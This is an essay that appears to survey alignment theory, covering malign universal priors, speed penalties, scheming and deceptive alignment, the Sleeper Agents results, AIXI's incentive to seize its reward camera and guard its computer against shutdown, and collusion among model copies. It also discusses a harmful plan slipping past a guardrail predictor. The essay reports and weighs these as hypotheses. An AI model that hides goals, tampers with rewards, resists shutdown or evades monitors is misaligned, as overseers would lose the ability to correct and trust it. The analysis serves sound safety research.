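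One such safeguard is an imitator that asks for help when its leading models disagree. This works only if the honest model is among those the imitator keeps. If the agents' program is ahead by 30 bits, the imitator has to keep models with as little as a billionth of the leader's weight. With a lead of 2,415 bits, as in the illustrative table, it would have to keep so many models that it would hardly ever act without asking for help.

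### What one wrong forecast can do

Solomonoff's error bound still holds if the prior is malign. Suppose all the hypotheses are deterministic and the agents' programs together have a thousand times the weight of the correct one. The predictor's total future log loss is then at most $\log_2 1001$, or just under 10 bits. Each time it gives the wrong bit a probability of a half or more, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most nine times. In the illustrative table, the limit is about 2,415.

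This reassures someone who makes millions of equally important forecasts, because the agents use up their weight whenever they deviate. It doesn't help when everything depends on one forecast, because the agents would deviate when an error is most useful to them. They also lose no weight if nobody observes the outcome. For example, a false forecast that a plan would be disastrous may ensure that nobody tries it.

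Manipulation is of little concern in routine uses. A reader of Xu's essay gave the example of testing a random number generator on 64-bit strings, which no distant civilisation would have a reason to influence. Xu thinks the Solomonoff prior's malignity is probably irrelevant in practice because the prior is difficult to approximate, but that similar arguments apply to cases that do matter.

He also proposes that people who do use the prior could defend themselves by letting precise historical events determine the reference machine. Agents would then have to simulate those events exactly to find out which machine to target. If every civilisation recognised the danger and refused to use the prior, agents would have no reason to try to manipulate it.

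### Penalties on time and memory

Levin's measure penalises slow programs only lightly, adding one bit to a program's score for each doubling of its running time. Even if the agents' program in the illustrative table needed $10^{240}$ steps, because it simulates a universe whose inhabitants simulate others, its score would rise only from 585 to 1,382, still below the honest program's score of more than 3,000. Such a speed prior therefore gives little protection against agents whose universe is simple enough.

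A strict time limit would exclude both the program that simulates our universe and the one that simulates another universe containing agents, because both take too long to run. The remaining hypotheses are shortcuts, such as statistical regularities and approximate models, and agents might be good at finding those. For example, a full simulation of our universe computes every molecule in the atmosphere, but an agent inside another program could invent weather forecasting. However, a program can also search for a fast approximation without containing agents, so agents have an advantage only if they search better or take fewer bits to describe.

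Readers of Wyeth's post debated this case. One favoured giving equal weight to all programs of a fixed length and dropping those that exceed a time limit. The resulting predictor is computable and keeps a loss bound like Solomonoff's for the programs within the limits. Another reader objected that the program that predicts best may itself be an inductor, with its own prior and possibly its own goals. It could keep its average error low and make false predictions only when they serve its goals. The first reader thought that an inner inductor would almost never be the shortest way to write a good predictor.

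An inner inductor that takes 5,000 bits to describe is worth including only if its prior fits the data more than 5,000 bits better than the outer prior does. That is unlikely when the outer prior already fits the world well, but quite possible when the outer prior is as crude as a uniform choice among programs.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, has argued that even very fast programs could be malign. Xu explains the idea with a program that classifies pictures by first searching for a neural network and then using it. Finding the fastest possible network would make the search longer, so the fastest program overall may use a network that is slower than necessary. Some of that network's running time could go to computation that serves another purpose.

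Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's unambitious agent relies on a penalty for memory. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator who gives it rewards, and opening the door ends the episode. It is designed to maximize only the current episode's reward, so nothing it could cause outside the room would help it. This argument fails if the agent adopts a world model in which its reward depends on later events outside the room. Such a model could fit all the data so far.

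The memory penalty is meant to exclude these models. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter assume that a model which tracks the outside world as well as the room needs more memory than one which tracks only the room. Under this assumption, if the penalty is strong enough, the models the agent eventually prefers give it no reason to influence the outside world. A program that simulated a whole civilisation during an episode would incur a far larger penalty than any that simulated only a room.

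The assumption is plausible for straightforward simulations but harder to defend for clever ones. Memory use isn't penalised between episodes, so a simulated civilisation could do its planning then and leave behind a compact routine. If each memory cell adds a one-bit penalty, a routine that predicts the room with 1,000 fewer cells than the true model gains 1,000 bits, which could offset up to 1,000 bits of extra description. A harsh penalty therefore favours economical agents as strongly as it disfavours wasteful ones. It is an open question whether the most economical predictor of a room would come from agents or from an ordinary search, and the theorem doesn't address it because the assumption rules such routines out.

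### What could carry over to trained networks

A neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each symbol, far too little to simulate a universe. The argument could apply to it only in a weaker form, in which the network reasons about possible simulators, as a person might. Kosoy thinks this weaker form is enough, because her three ingredients do not include unlimited computing power, so she expects the problem to affect speed priors and neural networks as well.

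Christiano's *Better priors as a safety problem* argues more broadly that fitting a neural network implicitly uses the wrong prior, since networks need a great deal of data and generalise in ways that people don't endorse. He regards this as a problem for alignment even if no simulated civilisations are involved. In discussing Xu's essay, he also said that the malignity of the universal prior is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. It requires a predictor much weaker than the agents among its hypotheses, and developers who want a capable system have other reasons to avoid building such a weak predictor.

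A network can have low average loss and still make a large error at one decisive moment, whatever causes the error, so that part of the argument applies to networks directly. The part about distant simulators requires much more. The network must represent hypotheses about such simulators and give them substantial weight, and the hypotheses must affect its output. Neither Christiano nor his critics cite a trained network in which anyone has observed this, and their disagreement rests on guesses about description lengths that nobody can measure. However, training might directly produce a program that deviates because of its own goals, without any influence from another universe.

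## Whether simplicity and speed favour models with hidden goals

Many networks can score equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. One might pursue a goal its developers never intended, and perform well in training only because that helps it reach the goal. *Deceptive Alignment* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how this could happen. With enough training, a network may come to represent both its training objective and the fact that training will modify it if it scores poorly. Scoring well then protects the goal it already has. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems.

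Here, a model has a goal if it works out which actions would lead to some outcome and picks them for that reason. A schemer must also recognise that it is in training and have a goal that extends beyond the period over which training rewards it. If a network has these abilities, a preference for short descriptions might favour hidden goals, while a preference for fast computation might work against them.

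### A short goal and a general planner

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that values gold coins would do well, and so would one that values the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or almost anything else, as long as collecting coins now gives it more power to get what it values later.

Carlsmith examines a simplified analysis by Evan Hubinger in which every model consists of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. The first two are the same in every model, so models differ in length only because their goals do. A model with the intended goal must contain enough detail to specify what the developers want. A schemer can have whichever long-term goal is shortest to describe, because its planner can work out that collecting coins serves that goal. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that hidden goals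 are the default outcome.

The saving from a simpler goal is smaller than it seems. A goal like "follow instructions helpfully and honestly" may need a long description, but a schemer has to represent honesty and helpfulness too, or it could not produce the behaviour that training rewards. Carlsmith supposes that a network with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1 per cent of them to at least 10,000 concepts of this kind. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, a millionth of the network. A schemer still needs those parameters, so it saves only on the bits that pick out one concept as its goal. If the network had $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 bits would be enough to give each a different label. An intended goal with a label of average length would therefore need at most 50 bits more than the hidden goal with the shortest label.

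Whether 50 bits matter depends on why training favours short descriptions. If training picks networks in proportion to $2^{-\text{length}}$, 50 bits multiply the odds of a hidden goal by about $10^{15}$. But short descriptions may help only because they leave parameters free for other work, the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing. In that case, the benefit is freeing about 50 parameters in a trillion.

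If training strongly selected for short goals and "maximise hydrogen" had the shortest description of any long-term goal, a model trained to collect coins should end up pursuing hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith doubts this. He adds that if goals connected with the training tasks are easier to encode, so is the intended goal. Strong selection for short goals would also weaken the motive for scheming, because performing well does not protect a model's current goal if training keeps replacing goals with shorter ones.

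### The cost of extra reasoning

A model that values gold coins can start looking for coins immediately, while a schemer that values paperclips first has to work out that collecting coins will help it get paperclips later. The schemer also has to check whether it is time to stop cooperating, and developers can make this harder by staging false opportunities. Some schemers might also sabotage their developers' work in the meantime, and avoiding detection would take still more computation.

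Carlsmith tries to estimate the first of these disadvantages. He imagines a network that can perform at most 10,000 consecutive steps on each input and needs ten of them to conclude that it should do well in training. This reasoning uses 0.1 per cent of the available computation, while a shorter goal saves at most 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. He concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a shorter goal.

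He acknowledges that the estimate is rough. A network might do this reasoning in parallel with useful work, or store the conclusion and reuse it. But storing it takes parameters, which reduces the saving in length. Training could also keep the stored habit of performing well and discard the goal that produced it. The result of the check for opportunities is harder to store because it depends on the situation.

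### How many bits a step is worth

We can learn little from comparing 0.1 per cent of the computation with 0.0001 per cent of the parameters unless we know how to weigh computation against parameters. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a hidden goal is 50 bits shorter than one with the intended goal, but takes 10,010 steps on an input instead of 10,000.

| How running time counts | Cost of the ten extra steps | Favoured goal |
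|---|---|---|
| Not at all, as in the universal prior | 0 bits | Hidden, by 50 bits |
| One bit per doubling, as in Levin's measure | 0.0014 bits | Hidden, by almost 50 bits |
| One bit per step | 10 bits | Hidden, by 40 bits |
| Five bits per step | 50 bits | Neither |
| Ten bits per step | 100 bits | Intended, by 50 bits |
| Strict limit of 10,000 steps | Excluded | Intended |

Under Levin's measure, the model with the hidden goal would have to run $2^{50}$ times as long to lose its advantage, so this kind of speed prior gives no real protection against a model that does only a little extra reasoning.

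Ordinary training does not explicitly penalise extra steps. A standard network performs the same amount of computation on every input, so the ten steps matter only if they displace useful computation and make the model's predictions worse. The added loss then accumulates over the data. If the log loss rises by a ten-millionth of a bit per token, the total over a billion tokens is 100 bits, twice the 50 bits saved by the shorter goal. For an exact Bayesian learner, this would reverse the result. If the network has idle capacity for the extra reasoning, its predictions don't get worse, and the 50-bit saving favours the model with the shorter goal. Real training is noisy, and differences this small may have no effect in either direction.

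Developers could increase the penalty on the extra reasoning that hidden goals require by limiting computation or putting models under time pressure. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's talk, rejects this as a main strategy because the resulting models would not be competitive. Carlsmith is more hopeful, since a mild penalty may be enough if the disadvantage of the extra reasoning already outweighs the advantage of a shorter goal.

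### Minimal circuits

Paul Christiano conjectured that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception, because any computation that doesn't contribute to the solution would slow the program down. Hubinger argues against this in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). A circuit here is an arrangement of logic gates without loops, and the minimal circuit for a task is the smallest one that performs it well enough.

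His argument starts from a set of tasks such as "classify this picture using these labelled examples". He assumes that the smallest circuit that reaches a given average score on the whole set works by learning, meaning that it searches for a good policy for each task and then runs that policy. He also assumes that this search finds a deceptive policy for at least one task in the set.

The next step combines all the tasks into one. The combined task starts in a situation from one of the original tasks and never moves into another, so a circuit scores well on it exactly when it scores well on average over the original tasks. The smallest circuit for the combined task is therefore the same learning circuit. It still runs a deceptive policy in the bad case, so this single task has a deceptive minimal circuit.

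The penalty on size fails here because it applies to the search and the policy combined. Suppose a quick search that uses a million gates finds a policy of 1,100 gates, while finding the best policy, which has 1,000 gates, would take a billion-gate search. The circuit with the quick search is about a thousand times smaller overall, but its policy has 100 more gates than necessary, and those gates could do the extra reasoning that deception requires. To prevent this, a penalty would have to make the circuit itself search for minimal circuits, and Hubinger leaves open how to do that.

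The construction is valid but proves little without its assumptions. As one commenter observed, the proof uses no property of deception, so it would work for any other kind of behaviour. It also doesn't require the circuit to perform search. It shows only that if a minimal circuit misbehaves on one task in a set, some single task has a minimal circuit that misbehaves. The reason to expect any misbehaviour comes from the assumption about learning.

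Another commenter questioned that assumption. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good policy directly, the commenter argued, but the minimal circuit is the smallest one that exists, even if nobody could find it. It could contain the finished policies and skip the search. Hubinger replied that stored answers grow with every additional task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. For example, following the slope downhill to find the minimum of any convex function (one shaped like a bowl) should beat looking up the answer in an enormous table. The commenter agreed about tables but still expected good direct rules to beat general search.

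Hubinger's reply makes learning plausible for sufficiently varied tasks, but it gives much less reason to think that the learned policy would be deceptive. His case for deception relies on the idea that fast searches tend to find simple policies, and that simple policies for complex tasks tend to have unintended goals. His argument therefore shows how a penalty on computation could fail if the simplicity argument is right, but it doesn't independently support the simplicity argument.

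### Counting goals

Carlsmith gives more weight to the number of goals that would lead to scheming. Few other goals would earn high rewards, so he considers schemers a serious possibility unless something in training works against them. He doesn't treat training as a random draw from all goals, and notes that people build cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a car. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model, somewhat more capable than people, that recognises when it is in training and has learned by standard methods from long and varied tasks.

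Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. They object that counting arguments would also predict that neural networks never generalise. In one of their examples, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ functions fit the training data perfectly. Almost all of these functions get nearly all the remaining problems wrong, yet the trained network generalised.

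Neural networks can fit their training data and still generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data but fail on new data. These networks did no better than chance on new examples, although their parameters were often close to those of networks that generalised well. Ordinary training avoided these bad solutions and reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data.

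Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle. Counting goals also gives different results depending on how one divides them up. In the discussion of that post, its author accepts that such counts provide some evidence, but thinks they provide less the further they are from how training works.

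Hubinger replies to Belrose and Pope that one should count programs rather than functions. Suppose a 500-bit program can add any two numbers, which gives it a weight of $2^{-500}$. A program that stores the 992 answers needs about 14,200 bits to do so. It can be extended to other problems in a vast number of ways, but each choice takes further bits, so all these programs together have a weight of about $2^{-14{,}200}$. Counting programs by weight therefore correctly predicts that the network learns to add.

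The same method can favour hidden goals even when each one has a longer description than the intended goal. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify that a model has some long-term goal, 40 more to specify which one, and only 30 in total to specify the intended goal. Each hidden goal then takes 50 bits and has about a millionth of the intended goal's weight. But if nearly every choice of the last 40 bits produces a schemer, the hidden goals have a combined weight of about $2^{-10}$, roughly a million times that of the intended goal.

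This answers the objection that counting always predicts overfitting. It doesn't establish the figures for goals, and Hubinger accepts that one can dispute whether "some long-term goal" takes fewer bits than the intended one. The calculation also requires a separate place in the model that can hold any goal. Belrose and Pope think trained networks are unlikely to have such a place, because a planner that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current task. They see a goal as a way of describing a pattern of behaviour, so on their view training has no independent list of goals to draw from.

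Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of networks are evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. One commenter replied that the argument is about systems that can already plan and deceive, so the difficulty of learning those abilities is no longer evidence against hidden goals. This is right about the general ability to plan, but using that ability on every input still takes computation, and the reply doesn't settle whether training directs it towards a hidden goal.

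Carlsmith notes that even a large difference in numbers might be easy to overcome. If there were $2^{100}$ hidden goals for every other goal that earns high rewards, and each training step could halve the number of candidates, 100 steps would offset this ratio. A very large model may receive more than a million updates. These updates help only if something in training distinguishes schemers from other models, such as the extra computation schemers use for their reasoning. If both score exactly the same, more of the same training leaves the odds unchanged.

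### Evidence from trained models

In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, cited in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, a model was trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to move right instead of seeking the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training games, the problem disappeared. This shows that training can produce an unintended goal when two goals fit the data equally well, and that a few examples can be enough to separate them. The experiment provides little evidence about scheming, because a model that plays a simple game doesn't understand its own training, whereas a schemer would understand it and fetch the coin wherever the researchers put it.

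Hubinger points to a different experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which he and others trained language models to misbehave under certain conditions. Some of these models wrote out deceptive reasoning before answering. Later safety training removed the hidden behaviour from small models but not from large ones, and training on adversarial examples made the written reasoning more deceptive. If ordinary training eliminated all unnecessary computation, this reasoning should have disappeared. The result is therefore evidence against relying on speed alone to remove hidden goals, at least in large models.

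The experiment doesn't show that training would produce a hidden goal, since the researchers built in the deceptive behaviour themselves. A critic added that reasoning a model learned directly may be harder or easier to remove than reasoning it derives from a goal. Hubinger agreed that the results are not definitive, but considered them the strongest evidence then available on whether training removes deception.

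Measurements of description length from 2025 bear less directly on the argument. Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured a simplicity bias that gives some support to weighting possible solutions by their length, but the small networks they studied could not plan. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues measured how far whole language models could be compressed, and a saving of 50 bits on a goal would be far too small to detect that way.

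## From prediction to action

To scheme, a model has to recognise that it is in training, which it can infer only from its inputs. How much a strong inductor can infer from limited data therefore matters for safety. It also matters for the proposal to keep a very capable system harmless by giving it only abstract mathematics, so that it never learns that people or computers exist. The online essay *Deriving Our World From Small Datasets* explores whether such a system could work this out anyway.

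### What a small data set can reveal

The essay describes a system that studies the first million primes to predict the next ones. It suggests that the system might also learn something about nature, since some cicadas have life cycles that last a prime number of years. One reader objected that primes are the same on planets with and without cicadas. In Bayesian terms, the list is equally probable whether or not cicadas exist, so it can't change the odds that they do. Description length leads to the same conclusion. A string $x$ carries at most about $K(x)$ bits of information about anything else, and a program of a few hundred bits can print the first million primes.

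Problems that people have selected carry more information about the world. Picking 1,000 problems from a million takes about 11,400 bits, and the choice may depend on what interests mathematicians and which proofs they can follow. Specifying where the data came from could take far fewer bits. Picking out one cubic light-year of the observable universe takes 108 bits, and one year of the Earth's history takes another 32, so another reader's estimate of about 70 bits for the Earth's position and the current year is too low. The same reader cites estimates that the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe fit into kilobits. If so, an inductor with unlimited time might identify our world from the choice of problems alone, provided enough of those 11,400 bits depend on the world.

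Computation is the tighter limit, because even if someone handed us the shortest program for the universe, we wouldn't have enough computing power to run it. The reader points out that methods which need less data tend to need more computation, and that GPT-3 became feasible by making the opposite trade and using hundreds of gigabytes of text. The essay's candidate for a tiny but revealing data set is the VIX, an index of expected swings in the American stock market. Thirty years of daily values, at 10 bits each, come to about 75,000 bits. A universal predictor might extract something about human fears from them, but a system with realistic resources would probably find little beyond statistical patterns, such as calm days following calm days. Even a short, fast program can be infeasible to find, as is the case with encrypted data.

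Recognising a test takes little evidence or computation. If one conversation in a thousand is a test, 10 bits of evidence raise the probability to about a half, and 17 bits raise it above 99 per cent. An oddly tidy scenario or a question with a single checkable answer could supply several of these bits, and a language model that has read about AI testing can notice such clues without simulating anything. If the model only predicts text, this inference just improves its predictions. But developers also train language models on rewards, which can teach a model to behave differently when it recognises a test.

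### What log loss does and does not reward

A predictor trained on a fixed file cannot lower its log loss by influencing the world. Its forecasts don't change the file, so it can lower the loss only by assigning higher probabilities to the symbols that occur in the file.

This changes if the forecasts affect the data. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability that a bank will fail. If the figure is above 50 per cent, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with a probability of 99 per cent. Otherwise they stay calm and it fails with a probability of 30 per cent. Announcing either 30 or 99 per cent is therefore accurate. But log loss favours announcing 99 per cent, which causes the run on the bank, because a near-certain outcome is easier to predict. The expected loss is 0.08 bits, compared with 0.88 bits for announcing 30 per cent.

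The best-scoring forecast can also be inaccurate. Suppose the chance of a strike is 20 per cent plus half of whatever figure the forecaster announces. The only accurate announcement is 40 per cent, with an expected loss of 0.971 bits. Announcing 18 per cent lowers the expected loss to 0.921 bits, although the chance of a strike is then 29 per cent. The loss falls because the lower figure makes the outcome more predictable, which outweighs the penalty for the error.

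Whether training exploits such effects depends on how it uses the score. Ordinary training treats the outcome as fixed and adjusts the predictor in the direction that would have improved its score on that outcome. This leaves out the announcement's effect on depositors, so the predictor could settle at either 30 or 99 per cent, depending on where it starts. A procedure that tries many forecasters in the real world and keeps those with the lowest losses includes this effect and would favour 99 per cent. So would a system that plans its announcements to minimise its future loss. Solomonoff's predictor does no such planning, because it computes its forecasts from a formula that involves no search for forecasts with useful consequences.

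### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's agent AIXI adds such a search to the universal predictor. At each step $t$, it takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give definitions that combine into a single rule for an agent whose lifetime ends at step $m$:

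$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,e_1\dots e_m}2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The last sum is the universal prior, except that the programs receive the actions as input while they print the percepts. The bracket contains the total reward in one possible future. The other sums average over the percepts that might arrive, and each maximum picks the best action given everything AIXI would have seen by that point. AIXI therefore takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose optimally at every later step.

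The formula therefore accounts for the value of information. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another is to pull an untried lever. There is a 20 per cent probability that the lever gives a reward of 1 on every pull, and otherwise it never gives any. With one step left, AIXI takes the safe action. With ten steps left, it pulls the lever once and returns to the safe action if it gets no reward, for an expected total of 5.6 instead of 5.

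AIXI is uncomputable, and a bad reference machine can ruin its behaviour. Leike and Hutter construct one prior that keeps AIXI on an arbitrary policy and another that makes it indifferent between all policies for its lifetime of $m$ steps. The reference machine for the second prior reads $m$ extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to flip some of AIXI's yes-or-no actions before the rest of the program receives them. Every pattern of flips has the same weight, so on average AIXI's actions make no difference to its predicted rewards. This machine is contrived, since every program on it is longer than $m$ bits. Still, the result rules out an invariance theorem for AIXI, so we can only predict what AIXI would do if we assume a reasonable reference machine.

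### Why such an agent might seize its reward signal

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably take control of the process that delivers its rewards. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The box removes the problem of defining what is good, so any remaining problem must have another cause.

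The rewards so far fit two hypotheses: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera records. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. From then on, the best plan is to control what the camera records and make sure nobody ever interferes.

Cohen lists six assumptions behind this conclusion:

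- The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of information.
- It does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
- Experiments are cheap.
- Some course of action open to the agent would give it secure control of the reward.
- An advanced agent will probably beat people in a contest that it is possible to win.

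The further ahead the agent plans, the larger a bias must be to be overwhelming. Suppose the camera hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe, so its probability is about one in a million. Suppose also that a test reduces reward by one unit, and that control of the camera would add 0.1 per second. The test then raises expected reward if the agent plans more than about 10.5 million seconds ahead, or 121 days. If the difference is 60 bits, the agent must plan more than 365 billion years ahead for the test to raise expected reward.

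Cohen thinks a chess program would have a bias of this size. The hypothesis "I get a reward when I win" is far simpler than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a way to interfere with that computer. But an agent that does useful work in the world already has to model cameras and computers, so the camera hypothesis needs few extra bits.

The conclusion is extreme because the formula puts no limit on effort. If an agent could raise its probability of maximal reward for the next million years from 99.9999 to 99.99999 per cent, it would use whatever energy that took, including energy that people need to grow food. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

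An interviewer suggested showing the agent sheets of paper during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message also has to reach the agent through some physical signal, such as a button. The camera hypothesis then becomes "the reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the data again and is only slightly longer. Repeated fixes of this kind might eventually add enough bits to make the hypothesis negligible, and Cohen would like people to investigate this.

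The agent could also write the highest possible reward straight into its own memory. Cohen answers that people would notice and switch it off, so an agent that plans for the long term would have to secure its computer as well.

Cohen considers a short horizon a more promising defence, and his unambitious agent relies on one. But an agent that maximises only the next hour's reward might go on collecting reward if it could break the clock that marks the end of the hour, so developers have to consider how long breaking it would take. Cohen also works on pessimistic agents, which judge each plan by the plausible model that predicts the worst result. Like the agent that could receive a very large negative reward, they avoid untried schemes.

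### Whether trained systems pursue reward

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that announced its launch in July 2026, believes that agents which keep learning from rewards and plan over long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It acknowledges that this claim needs to be more rigorous. A critic commenting on the announcement argued that one can define a series of ever more capable agents that converges to AIXI, but that this doesn't show that the systems developers train will follow that path.

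Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, argues that current AI systems partly resemble AIXI. A pretrained network is close to a predictive model whose inner workings nobody can read, and AIXI's predictor looks the same from outside. Developers then train the network on explicit rewards. So far, AI systems have helped improve themselves mainly by speeding up software engineering, rather than by rewriting themselves in ways AIXI can't represent. But Wyeth concedes that reward training produces a policy without a separate planning step, so the AIXI picture may overstate how much of a model's reasoning developers can inspect.

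The alignment researcher Alex Turner objects that a trained policy does not aim at reward. Training uses rewards to change the network's parameters, and the resulting policy need not represent reward, just as evolution selected people for reproductive success without making most of them care about it directly. Cohen replies that a capable agent must be able to find out what counts as success in a new situation. Someone playing an unfamiliar video game, for instance, watches the score. The agent can tamper with whatever observation fills this role. He adds that evolution is slow and works only through lives that people have lived, whereas a training procedure can also use imagined cases. Sperm banks are too recent to have shaped human instincts, but a designer with a model of the world could train a policy in advance to handle them.

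This reply works for agents that have to discover their goal from feedback while they act. Wyeth notes that today's language models mostly don't receive rewards in use, although he expects developers to run them on longer tasks with continual learning. He describes three ways a highly capable system might stop pursuing reward. The mechanism that delivered rewards in training may be missing in use, the system may come to treat rewards as just another part of physics, or it may have pursued a stand-in for reward all along. He has become less worried about the last two, because training rewards success on many kinds of tasks and he sees no reason why a change of circumstances, such as a new date, would disrupt a system's goal but not its abilities.

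One reason to expect this difference is that a loss of ability lowers the score in almost every task, so training corrects it, whereas a stand-in goal doesn't lower the score until pursuing it stops earning reward. The model that learned to move right in the video game could still play well after the researchers moved the coin. Cohen answers that an advanced agent would try both goals to see which one earns the reward, but this again requires the agent to receive rewards in the new situation.

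The critic of AIXI Labs raised a different problem, which is that AIXI treats the reward as the thing to maximise, while developers use rewards to signal what they want. Developers have settled on pretraining followed by short, separate episodes with a fairly secure reward channel, because this makes it relatively easy to judge behaviour in an episode and predict how the model will generalise. They also have an incentive to make sure any new method still follows the signal. This makes convergence to AIXI less likely by default, but offers less protection if commercial pressure favours systems that keep learning over weeks of independent work. The argument about seizing the reward signal applies most directly to those systems.

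### Agents that are part of their world

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game by pressing buttons but can't be changed by anything in it. AIXI's hypotheses include only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI itself is harder to compute than that, so a world that contains AIXI might not be among its hypotheses. The universal predictor has the same problem when its forecasts affect the world, because its error bound assumes that the data come from a computable source.

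The most direct repair is to apply the universal prior to the whole history, including the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and prove that it can fail in a simple environment where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct rewards shrinks to zero, while ordinary AIXI's prior keeps it above a fixed positive number. The lost probability goes to the possibility that no further symbol arrives. If each forecast is rescaled so that the probabilities of the possible symbols add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that, even without rescaling, the agent might never choose the actions that make it fail.

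Another repair gives the agent and all its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can use the same oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than its environments, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, partly because a program can compute approximations of such an agent that converge in the limit. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would handle improving its own code.

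*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on such oracles. The agent's hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent, so it predicts its own actions along with its percepts and treats each as evidence about the other. If describing one agent takes 10,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 20,000, but describing two copies of the same agent takes only slightly more than 10,000. The universal prior therefore favours universes in which agents resemble each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

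An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what another player will do can act differently as a result. In a prisoner's dilemma, let two players score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and a lone cooperator 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so under standard game theory, a player should defect. But if an agent believes the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability $c$, its expected score is $3c$ from cooperating and $c + 5(1-c)$ from defecting. It therefore cooperates if $c$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Two copies of one AI model could easily make the same choice more often than that.

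Meulemans and colleagues present this as a way for AI systems to cooperate, but copies of one model could use the same reasoning to act together against their overseers, without exchanging messages. Cohen describes a related weakness in using AI systems to guard a more advanced one. The advanced agent could offer the guards permanent control of their own rewards, and if they also seek reward, they have no reason to refuse. Treating AIXI as part of its world describes real agents better, but it does not weaken the argument about reward.

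Language models resemble these agents in that a model trained on conversations uses the same network to predict its own words and the user's, whereas AIXI never predicts its own actions.

### A predictor without goals

If the danger comes from choosing actions to maximise reward, one safeguard is to leave out that step. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. They are less confident than Cohen and Hutter about training systems to imitate people, because imitators could inherit and amplify human faults. An imitator that asks for help when its models disagree would still act, whereas Scientist AI would assist human researchers and serve as a guardrail around systems that act.

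As a guardrail, the predictor might estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause serious harm, and a fixed rule could block any action whose estimate is above one in 10,000. But an agent that searches for highly rewarded plans could find harmful ones that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. If the agent considers a million harmful plans and the predictor badly underestimates the risk of one in every 100,000 of them, ten will pass, and the agent needs only one. The predictor therefore has to be accurate on the plans that a capable agent would select, which ordinary data may rarely contain.

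The main difficulty is keeping the predictor free of goals. AIXI's formula combines a predictor with a rule for picking the action with the best predicted result, which shows how little separates a predictor from an agent. A user could supply that rule by repeatedly asking the predictor which step would best achieve some aim and then taking that step. Agency could also arise inside the predictor, because it has to model how people and AI systems plan, and a low average loss would not reveal it. Bengio and colleagues describe Scientist AI as non-agentic by design but also outline ways to guard against agentic behaviour that emerges unexpectedly.

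If developers keep the versions of the predictor whose forecasts most often come true in use, they may favour forecasts that make themselves come true, as in the example of the bank. Developers can remove this incentive by scoring the predictor only on events that its forecasts could not have affected, but then it can't learn from much of its own use.

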